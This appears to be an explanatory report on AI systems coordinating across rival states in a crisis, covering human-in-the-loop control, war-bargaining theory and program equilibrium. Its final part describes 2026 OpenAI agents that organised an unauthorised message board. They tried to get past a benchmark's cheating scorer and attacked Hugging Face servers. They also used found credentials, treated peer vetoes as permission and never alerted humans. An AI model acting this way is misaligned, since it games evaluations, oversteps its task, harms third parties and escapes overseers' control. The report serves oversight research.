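# AI systems that coordinate across rival institutions in a crisis, and human control over security decisions

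## What these systems are and what human command means

Governments, armed forces and companies now use AI systems to sort intelligence, rank threats and draft responses. Two adversaries may each run such a system, and the two systems may eventually interact, by exchanging messages or by reacting to each other's moves. The people in charge on both sides would keep the legal right to decide, but it is harder to say whether they would still be deciding in practice. There is no public example of such an exchange between two states in a crisis, so part of the explanation relies on an invented case.

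### The A and B case

Suppose States A and B claim the same stretch of coast, and an undersea data cable is cut a few miles offshore. The cause could be a dragged anchor or sabotage, and naval vessels of both states were nearby. Each state runs a crisis system, a set of AI models that processes radar, ship-tracking data and intercepted signals, estimates what the other side will do next and recommends responses to the officers on duty. The two systems, System A and System B, can also exchange messages. Within a minute, System A could send a query about one of B's patrol boats, System B could send back the boat's track, and the two could produce a plan for both navies to withdraw ten miles while a repair ship goes in. The plan becomes a joint proposal when the systems submit it to their governments for approval.

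System A and System B are governance AI systems, which an institution uses to assess threats, recommend or carry out decisions, or negotiate on its behalf. The term is defined by function, so a language model that drafts a warning and a program that ranks targets both count if an institution relies on them for that work.

The principal of a system is the person or institution on whose behalf it acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the word in much the same way, for an individual, a group or some other entity. When the principal is a state, the term covers a chain of people. System A acts for State A, but the person who reads its output overnight is a duty officer, who answers to a commander, who answers to a minister.

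Rival institutions are bodies with conflicting interests and no common superior that commands both. They include rival states and competing companies, although the companies usually share a court system and a regulator. A security decision is a decision on the use of force, alert levels, cyber operations or emergency powers. This includes raising the navy's alert level but not sending out the repair ship, though sending the ship may well prompt a security decision.

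Coordination is sanctioned if both governments authorised the exchange of messages, and unsanctioned if the systems trade messages or act together in a way that no principal has authorised, even if everyone likes the result.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writing describes human control by where a person stands relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, picks an action and carries it out:

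- With a human in the loop, a person must approve the action first.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, and a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts with no further human intervention.

The vocabulary of human control comes from weapons policy. The US Department of Defense sets out its categories of weapon autonomy in Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. According to a primer by the US Congressional Research Service (2026), these categories depend on the human operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is, and international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The term "in the loop" is narrower here than in everyday use. Under the definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), such a weapon may engage only targets or target groups that a human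 operator has selected, and the category includes "fire and forget" munitions. A human in the loop in this sense has chosen the target but may not be able to call the missile back.

The human's role in these systems is often a setting that can be changed. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the military lawyer Brian Cox on a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator". Similarly, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. If that is right, a government under pressure could move its people out of the loop just by changing an order, without buying or building anything.

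Most governance AI systems do not fire weapons, so the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" need adapting here. In the A and B case, an officer in the loop reads every outgoing message before it is sent. An officer on the loop watches the traffic and can cut the connection, but cannot recall messages that System B has already received. Each state chooses its own setting. If A requires approval and B does not, the exchange runs at the speed of A's officers. If neither requires it, no human sets the pace. A state may well also use different settings for different actions, such as sharing ship positions freely but requiring a signature for anything that moves a ship.

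### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the legal right to decide, while effective authority is actual influence over the outcome, which depends on having information, time and a real ability to refuse. A person can have full formal authority and little effective authority. Suppose the defence minister of State A receives the joint proposal at four in the morning, with ten minutes to answer, a summary written by System A and the news that B has already accepted. She has the legal right to refuse, but her effective authority depends on whether she can find out anything for herself and on the consequences of refusing.

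Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish two ways AI could enter a state's decision to use force. One is automated self-defence, where a system responds on its own, for instance to a cyber attack, and its response starts the conflict. The other is decision support, where a system predicts or recommends and humans remain the "final arbiters". They worry that decision support is prone to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They think fluent language models make this bias worse, because users credit the models with judgement they only imitate.

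Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, goes further and argues that automation shifts authority from humans to machines in ways that nobody may have chosen or fully understood. Both arguments describe a tendency, and neither measures how often a commander or minister has deferred. The mechanisms by which humans could lose effective authority in an emergency need separate evidence.

### How several systems can fail together

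Everything so far could apply to a single system and its users. With two systems, new failures become possible even if each works as its owner intended. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by the systems' objectives and by whether people want the systems to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to fit their actions together. In the A and B case, both states want their ships to keep clear of each other in the dark, but each system follows its own navy's habits and the two recommend courses through the same water. Hammond and colleagues produced a small version of this in simulation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on US driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 runs, while the specialised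 pair failed in 31 of 40. Better models would presumably do better at this, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as systems get better at communicating. The structure of the problem still carries over to cases like A and B, since each model was correct by its own rules.

Conflict, in their usage, includes more than fighting. It covers any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that another available outcome would leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off. For example, A and B would both prefer that neither navy go on high alert, yet each system recommends going first in case the other does. Making the systems obedient does not solve this, because if two governments want incompatible things, two systems that serve them faithfully will work toward incompatible goals.

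For rivals in a security crisis, collusion means coordination between AI systems against the interests of their principals or of third parties. The classic case of collusion is a pair of firms that secretly fix prices at their customers' expense. Between A and B, the two systems could both report the cut as an accident to close the matter quickly, and both leave out the ship track that points to sabotage.

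That last category is much harder to apply to states than to firms. The law bars competing firms from agreeing on prices, but no such rule covers A and B, and most outsiders would be glad to see their systems cooperate. A plan for mutual withdrawal is ordinary diplomacy if both governments asked for one. It may look like collusion to a minister in A who learns a week later that System A gave up a patrol zone to get it. The label therefore depends on what the principals authorised and what they knew, so a log of the messages alone would not be enough to decide whether it applies.

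Hammond and colleagues also expect general progress in AI to reduce miscoordination, but they think it could worsen conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals and more capable agents will pursue their goals more effectively. This forecast, based on the structure of the problem, is plausible.

### Who makes the rules for both sides

How much anyone can do about such failures depends on whether the systems share any rules. In August 2026, Australia's Gradient Institute published a framework for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes three settings by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

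Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change or switch off any of them. If System A is a dozen agents belonging to State A's navy and foreign ministry, and one authority in State A controls them all, then singular governance applies among those agents. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their own agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or take from a mediating body. An alliance that links its members' systems under one protocol would be an example. Open environments have no central authority. Agents deal with counterparties that nobody vouches for, distrust is the default, and any rules come from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

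Reid and colleagues write mostly about commercial organisations and do not place states on this scale, but by their criterion rival states belong in the open setting unless they have agreed otherwise. No authority above A and B could inspect both systems or order both to stop. A treaty that fixed the form of the messages and required a shared record would formally move the exchange into the federated setting, but the federation would be weak because either party could withdraw during the crisis, when the rules matter most. Competing companies are better placed because a marketplace or a regulator can bind both.

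### What is in use in late 2026

Armed forces already use decision-support systems on a large scale. The best-documented is Maven Smart System, the US military's command-and-control software from the data-analytics company Palantir. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, users can identify targets, weigh response options and track outcomes in one interface. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reported in March 2026 that Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, one component proposes which weapon to assign to which target, and every US combatant command has it. NATO acquired a version in March 2025.

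Use of Maven Smart System is spreading fast. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 "active" users in March, so the two counts probably define a user differently. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and by late November the Coast Guard was pursuing it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

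The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer says Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. This official is responsible for the programme, and "helped" could mean a large or a small contribution. Tom's Hardware also relays a claim that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and a report that one Army corps matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell with about 20 people. These two figures come from different settings, but if 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation could get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

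Other countries have comparable tools. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a study-group paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which process data for targeting. It also lists Ukraine's use of Palantir software to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. University researchers in China have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations.

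Nearly all of this concerns how to fight a war that has already begun. The A and B case is about whether to start one, and there is little evidence on that. Erskine and Miller say that AI contributes to such decisions indirectly, through intelligence analysis, and that contractors have reportedly tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks. They predict a more direct role, which they call "imminent and inevitable".

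Companies have agents that work across organisational boundaries, mostly under tight limits. From conversations with a selection of firms in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found two main patterns: internal productivity agents whose output people or programs can check, and customer-facing agents with narrow tasks and strict guardrails. Systems of agents that firms had deliberately connected to each other were "rare". Consumers' own agents had begun to use company services. Walmart uses a chatbot from the firm Pactum to renegotiate terms with smaller suppliers in several countries, and the chatbot reaches a deal in most of its negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf*. However, suppliers are trading partners, and a contract dispute is very different from a naval standoff.

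Foreign ministries use AI to prepare their people. Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a summit session at which an official explained that Germany's foreign ministry uses AI to process large volumes of documents and support negotiations. Singapore's foreign minister built a searchable "second brain" from speeches and transcripts. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* proposes a rehearsal space in which agents simulate how other delegations would react to a draft. Some experiments go beyond preparation. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) describes a Pentagon-funded laboratory that tests chatbots on questions of war and peace, and wider research on whether AI can draft peace agreements or monitor ceasefires.

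No state is publicly known to let its AI system negotiate with a rival's. A search of news and web coverage up to November 2026 found no case, and *Can AI broker peace?* (The Star, 2026) says "no serious diplomat" would bet on an AI system to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine. The planned US-China incident line on AI risk, discussed in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), would connect governments rather than AI systems. A secret arrangement or quiet trial would leave no public trace, so the absence of reports is only moderate evidence that none exists.

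## Why rivals in a crisis would let their AI systems deal with each other

If State A lets System A exchange messages with System B, every message reveals something about what State A can see and what worries it. A government would accept that disclosure only if contact solved a problem that its diplomats cannot solve alone. Research on the causes of war describes several such problems, and most of it is decades older than the AI systems that might now help.

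### How two states miss a deal that both prefer

War harms the winner as well as the loser, so both sides would usually do better to settle their dispute without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two parties who must divide $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon asks what stops rational leaders from agreeing on such a split, and he finds two main answers convincing.

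One reason rivals fight instead of settling is that each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If two states are disputing $100 and each is privately sure of winning, each expects a fight to be worth $80 after its costs, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each also gains from looking stronger and more determined than it is, so its rival discounts what it says. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the state secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

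Honesty can also put a state at too great a disadvantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. To convince the Russians, Japan would have had to explain how it planned to win, which might have made the plan fail.

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem. Both sides know the facts and like the deal, but at least one would have a reason to break it later, and no higher authority can enforce it. A large advantage from striking first creates this problem. If whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins 75% of the time, attacking first is worth $55 to each side, and no split gives both of them $55. Fearon doubts that leaders often face an advantage this large, and he does not find them reasoning this way even in July 1914. A smaller advantage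 still reduces the number of safe splits. If the first attacker wins 60% of the time, each side needs at least $40 to hold back.

Both problems would arise over the cut cable. State B would deny cutting it, and State A would expect that denial whether or not it was true. If the two navies then agreed to withdraw ten miles, whichever left last would briefly have the site to itself.

### Fear of being attacked first

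The economist Thomas Schelling studied a related danger, in which neither side wants to attack but each fears that the other will. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, yet either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling had asked in a 1958 paper for the RAND Corporation, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, whether each side's fear could increase the other's until two rational players attacked for no other reason.

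In Schelling's first model, the two sides switch abruptly from peace to attack. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality. If that chance is 20% for both, they still choose peace. If it is 80% for one of them, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks as well. Both choose to attack once either side's chance passes 50%, and extra suspicion below that point does not change what they choose.

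Fearon cites Robert Powell's argument that rational adversaries would not fall into this kind of spiral. Even so, Schelling's result suggests that contact between the two sides could be valuable in a crisis already close to the tipping point.

### The two-thirds threshold

An assurance game makes this easier to calculate. In such a game, both sides like mutual restraint best, but restraint is dangerous if the other side does not reciprocate. States A and B each choose whether to stand their navy down or keep it on alert, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

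| | B stands down | B stays on alert |
|---|---|---|
| **A stands down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A stays on alert** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) uses the same numbers to illustrate a war caused only by mutual distrust. The game has two stable outcomes in which each side makes a definite choice. Either both stand down or both stay on alert, and in each case neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

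Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B standing down. If A stands down, it expects 4*p*. If A stays on alert, it expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Standing down is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3. A government that is 60% confident that its rival will stand down would therefore stay on alert, even though the outcome it most wants is for both to stand down. Its rival may make the same calculation and stay on alert too.

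The threshold depends heavily on how badly a state suffers if it stands down alone. Suppose A could detect a broken promise within minutes and get its ships back on alert, which raises its payoff for standing down alone from 0 to 1. Standing down is then worth 3*p* + 1, and the threshold falls to 1/2. Faster detection can therefore make standing down sensible even if neither state trusts the other more than before.

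### Why a promise may change nothing

Game theorist Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) argues that B can't reassure A just by announcing that it will stand down. B benefits if A stands down, whatever B itself plans to do. B gets 4 instead of 0 if it also stands down, and 3 instead of 2 if it stays on alert. B would therefore make the promise in either case, so A can't infer B's plan from it.

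Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection on students in Barcelona, who played for small sums. In each pair, one player could send the other a written note saying which action they intended to take. He used three sets of payoffs, one of which had the same two-thirds threshold as the A and B game. Pairs reached the better outcome 16% of the time with no note, 86% when the sender wrote the note before choosing an action, and 38% when the sender chose first and wrote the note afterwards. Under the most conservative statistical test, the 38% result was not significantly different from the result with no note.

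People therefore believe such promises more than Aumann's argument implies they should, at least when the promise comes before the decision. They also had good reason to believe them, since most senders did what they had written. But in a prisoner's dilemma, where senders always did better by breaking the promise, 79% of notes promised cooperation and only about one sender in ten kept the promise. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, by Clark, Kay and Sefton, reports results closer to Aumann's view. Both players sent messages in a game like Aumann's. According to Charness, they promised the better action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time, though they took it even less often, 19% of the time, when they could not communicate.

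The players had far less at stake than states do in a crisis, so the finding about when the note came may matter more for states than the percentages do. In a crisis, ships have often sailed and orders have gone out before a diplomat speaks, which resembles the version where the note came last.

Fearon thinks two states could easily solve a pure assurance problem by communicating, and he finds it far-fetched that they would go to war over one. He may be right if each is sure of the other's preferences. But A may not know it is playing this game. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is an opportunist, which would keep its navy on alert and exploit A's withdrawal. Then *p* cannot be higher than 60%, and A stays on alert. An opportunist would send the same reassuring message as a peaceful B, so the assurance problem becomes Fearon's problem of private information.

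### What contact between AI systems could add

An AI system can help in a crisis only if it changes what the rival can check, the range of deals the two sides can explore, or the consequences of breaking a deal. A system that merely repeated its government's assurances would be no more believable than an ambassador who did the same.

Checking is the most promising of these for the cable dispute. System B could release one patrol boat's track for one hour, with a digital signature showing that nobody had altered the file since the sensor recorded it. B could disclose even less with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, B might prove that none of its recorded tracks came within a mile of the cable, while keeping its patrol routes secret. This would ease the problem Japan faced in 1904, when the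 evidence that might have persuaded Russia was also evidence Russia could have used against Japan.

Such a proof is only as reliable as its data. If B left a submarine out of the records, the proof would still be mathematically valid. The method also works better for positions than for intentions, since no sensor records how much a government is willing to lose over a stretch of coast.

Still, some secrets hurt the side that keeps them. Schelling made this point about the 1955 "open skies" proposal for guarding against surprise attack. A state that is not planning an attack gains if its rival can see that it isn't. He also mentioned work by Arthur Lee Burns on a third party that provokes a war between two others through an act whose source is unclear, and on warning systems that let one side see what is on the other's radar. A severed cable is that sort of act. If a third party cut it, A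 and B would both benefit from comparing radar records quickly.

Rivals would find it harder to verify how easily each other's warning systems will raise the alarm. In Schelling's analysis, a more sensitive system catches more real attacks but also produces more false alarms, and a false alarm can itself start a war. As one side becomes more likely to attack by mistake, the other tends to make its own system more sensitive, which puts both in greater danger. Both would be better off agreeing to react less readily, but Schelling saw that such a deal would be hard to police, because sensitivity depends partly on how long someone will wait to be sure, which a rival cannot observe. When software decides when to react, the waiting time is a value in a program, which an inspector could in principle read. The inspected side would then have to show that it actually runs the program the inspector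 read, and that no officer will overrule it.

The second possible gain is speed. Fearon points out that most disputes between states have many parts and leave room for side payments, so a compromise nearly always exists. Two systems could compare thousands of packages that combine a withdrawal distance, a repair schedule, a joint inspection and perhaps fishing rights, while human negotiators might get through a handful overnight. But a faster search doesn't reduce bluffing. If System A bargains faithfully for State A, it has the same reasons to exaggerate as State A, and B will take that into account.

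Speed is more useful for breaking one risky step into many small ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling with the idea that parties can build trust by dividing a bargain into consecutive parts. The two navies could withdraw a tenth of a mile at a time, with each system confirming the other side's move before recommending the next, rather than withdraw ten miles on a promise. A navy that cheated would gain only a tenth of a mile before its rival stopped. Humans could do this by radio, but a hundred rounds of checking would be slow and tiring. The technique doesn't help against a surprise missile strike, which does its damage all at once.

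### Promises written as programs

The third possible gain is a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if the other side is bound by a matching one. Governments already make such promises, but a rival has to trust them to honor the condition. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs that can read each other's code could remove that need for trust.

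His construction is easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so two rational players who meet once will both defect and end up with 1 each. Tennenholtz's change is to have the players submit programs that choose for them:

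1. Each player writes a program and hands it in. Each program receives the full text of the other as its input.
2. Suppose A submits this rule: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."
3. If B submits the same text, both programs find a match and cooperate, and each player gets 2.
4. If B submits anything else, A's program defects. B then gets 1 at most, so B has no reason to switch.

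Cooperation is now an equilibrium even in a game played only once, because a player who betrays the other is punished in the same round. In ordinary repeated games, players cooperate because they fear losing future cooperation, so they must expect to play again.

The same rule works in the assurance game if "stand down" replaces "cooperate" and "stay on alert" replaces "defect". It also gets around Aumann's objection, because B's program will carry out B's choice rather than just announce what B intends to do, and A's program reads it before either navy moves.

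The construction is very fragile because one extra space in B's text makes both programs defect, even if they would otherwise behave identically. Rival navies that wrote their software separately would never produce matching text, so they would have to agree on it beforehand, and that agreement would already solve much of the problem. A program that tolerated differences in text could simulate the other one and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent, so the chain of simulations eventually stops.

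Many governance AI systems are built on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical values, and nobody can reliably tell from those values what the network will do in a new crisis. A small, separate program with a simple rule would be readable, but it could handle only situations its designers had foreseen. A rival that can read your decision rule also learns exactly how far it can push before you respond.

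A deeper problem for human control is that the commitment is believable only if A's government cannot change the program's choice at the last minute. If the defence minister keeps a veto, B has to guess whether she will use it, and the original uncertainty returns. A can therefore make the commitment more credible in this way only by reducing the minister's freedom to decide.

### Threats become credible too

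A rule such as "I stand down if you do, and otherwise I stay on alert" contains both a promise and a threat. Any technology that makes one believable also makes the other believable, and a state could use it only to make threats.

Binding commitments sometimes keep the peace. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes two countries that both claim a piece of territory. Either could seize it by mobilising alone, but if both mobilise, war is likely. If the first country can bind itself to mobilise whenever the second does, the second sees that a land grab would lead to war and holds back. But both sides may bind themselves to incompatible positions. State A might commit its navy to go on full alert if any B warship comes within five miles of the cable, while B commits to sending a warship with every repair ship. Each commitment might have worked alone, but together they guarantee an alert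 that neither side wanted. A false reading could also trigger A's alert.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. In two studies, they showed members of the public ambiguous and explicit nuclear threats. Some of the explicit threats involved automated nuclear systems. Respondents found the automated threats more credible than the non-automated ones. Explicit threats in general were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones.

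The case for automation looks weaker on effectiveness. In the second study, which Schwartz and Horowitz describe as the harder test, automated threats were somewhat more effective than other explicit threats, but the difference was not statistically significant. Almost all of their other main results appeared in both studies, and the results held after controlling for hawkishness, political identification, education and gender. They found that explicit nuclear threats have drawbacks, especially when automated.

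Survey respondents do not have to live with the consequences, so the results are only weak evidence about how leaders would behave. They still support the worry that if automation makes a threat more believable, a government may be tempted to take its own people out of the decision for that reason. If the rival believes the threat but is not much more likely to back down, the government has taken on extra risk for little benefit.

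### Proposals between states, and their weaknesses

Most proposals for AI in diplomacy involve only one side using it, as in the simulated rehearsals that NYU's Center on International Cooperation has suggested. That may help negotiators prepare, but it cannot show a rival anything. Work that comes closer to addressing commitments between states mainly treats AI as a cause of war. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a race toward superintelligence. It argues that both, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk that a state will attack a rival before the rival develops superintelligence.

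In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reduce that risk by convincing its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is a public vow, which would damage the government's reputation if it broke its word. Others are writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and using hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities. They also discuss escrow mechanisms, which they consider speculative.

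Patell and Guest raise two serious objections to their own idea. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change, because new people take office and power may change those who already hold it. They conclude that credible restraint is difficult if the United States is certain to gain such power alone, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty, when adversaries may need only some reassurance to decide against a preventive war.

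Both objections apply to a deal between System A and System B, and the second may be more serious for software than for governments. A ministry's outlook usually takes months or years to change, while an update could change how System B behaves overnight, after A's inspectors have left. This favours narrow, short commitments. A rule that covers one repair ship for two days offers little reward for cheating, and A would need B to freeze its software only until the cable is fixed.

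## AI agents that organised without permission: two cases from 2026

A link between System A and System B would begin with permission from two governments. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents twice made contact with each other without anyone's permission. The agents all belonged to one company rather than to rivals, but these are the best-documented cases of unsanctioned coordination.

In the larger case, about 700 agents took part in a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did. The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the text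 a model writes as it works through a problem. Claims about what an agent believed or intended are based on that text.

### How isolated agents found each other

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. To prove it has succeeded, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag". Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but they all installed software from the same repository, where they could see one another's activity.

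Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed the other agents and left a request for ideas in the repository. It later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became a shared message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. PHASEONE10841 had not known that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours before it started this one.

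Training probably explains much of this. According to OpenAI, agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the repository since May. Most of the July activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI thinks the model extended this habit to improvised channels, and that training then rewarded it for doing so. More serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more frequent during one training run.

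According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI trained both models.

### Assignments, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The second agent wrote that it should find a way to delegate instead of owning everything, and then sent hundreds of assignments. In its active periods it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on.

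Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point held an assignment traceable to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but even the low end would be a lot of influence for an agent that nobody had put in charge.

The agents also developed rules to avoid getting in each other's way. A shared resource could have an "owner", and agents posted HOLD, VETO or STOP to delay or block an action. In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to change it. The file disappeared and the owner stopped answering. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule, so it looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and waited for a veto. When none came, it restored the file. The owner thanked the teammate when it returned.

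Other episodes went less smoothly. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. At least 19 agents posted keys and together sent 429 signed messages, but at least one recipient seems to have acted on such a message without checking the signature.

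Some agents treated the board as a source of permission, which is the more worrying development for human control. One agent that had gained access to credentials for a cloud computing service reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that there were no HOLDs against using them, so it was free to see what they would open. In another case the board's rules prevented harm. An agent asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent complied. In both cases the agent took the question to its peers and did not ask a human.

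### Why so many joined the attack

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they did not simply submit the flag. Much of the work on the board aimed to get past this check, and the agents hoped to find information about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems.

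On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20%. Of the 533 agents active on the board in this period, over 90% joined. These agents were already using an unauthorised channel and were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so the figure is poor evidence of what a randomly chosen agent would have done.

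Orders explain only a small part of the rush. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer, 25 were acting on an assignment or an agreed division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, but most of these agents seem to have joined because they wanted the same information.

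Some agents ran experiments that could crash their own environment or ruin their attempt at the task, so that others could learn from the results. One agent promised to run such a test, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result "saves hundreds". The first agent appears to have run the test.

These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many volunteers had little budget left, or thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag in the wrong way. The agent that first proposed one series of experiments withdrew its own contribution minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Some sacrifices were larger. One agent still had a very large budget when others persuaded it to end its run early, although it too suspected its chances were close to zero.

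Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept attacking but would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A more typical agent acknowledged the breach and carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A search of all the transcripts found three to six examples of agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. The search may have missed cases, but it would have to have missed a great many for reporting to be common.

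### What OpenAI's staff noticed

People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use took the repository offline, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy on 6 July, which erased the old messages. It restarted its cyber tests the next day, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

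OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. It connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after the attack was over and four days after Hugging Face announced a breach. A large group of agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended those runs, but they do not know. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

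OpenAI ran every agent, which the Australian framework on multi-agent systems calls singular governance, so this setting should have been easy to control. OpenAI had full formal authority throughout, but it lacked effective authority for almost two weeks because the people who could have stopped the agents did not understand what they were seeing.

Erasing the messages also left the cause in place. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, so the model could bring the habit to a clean system. Agents can help each other even if they don't run at the same time. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material left by the July group and used it to regain administrator access to the repository.

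### How far to trust the record

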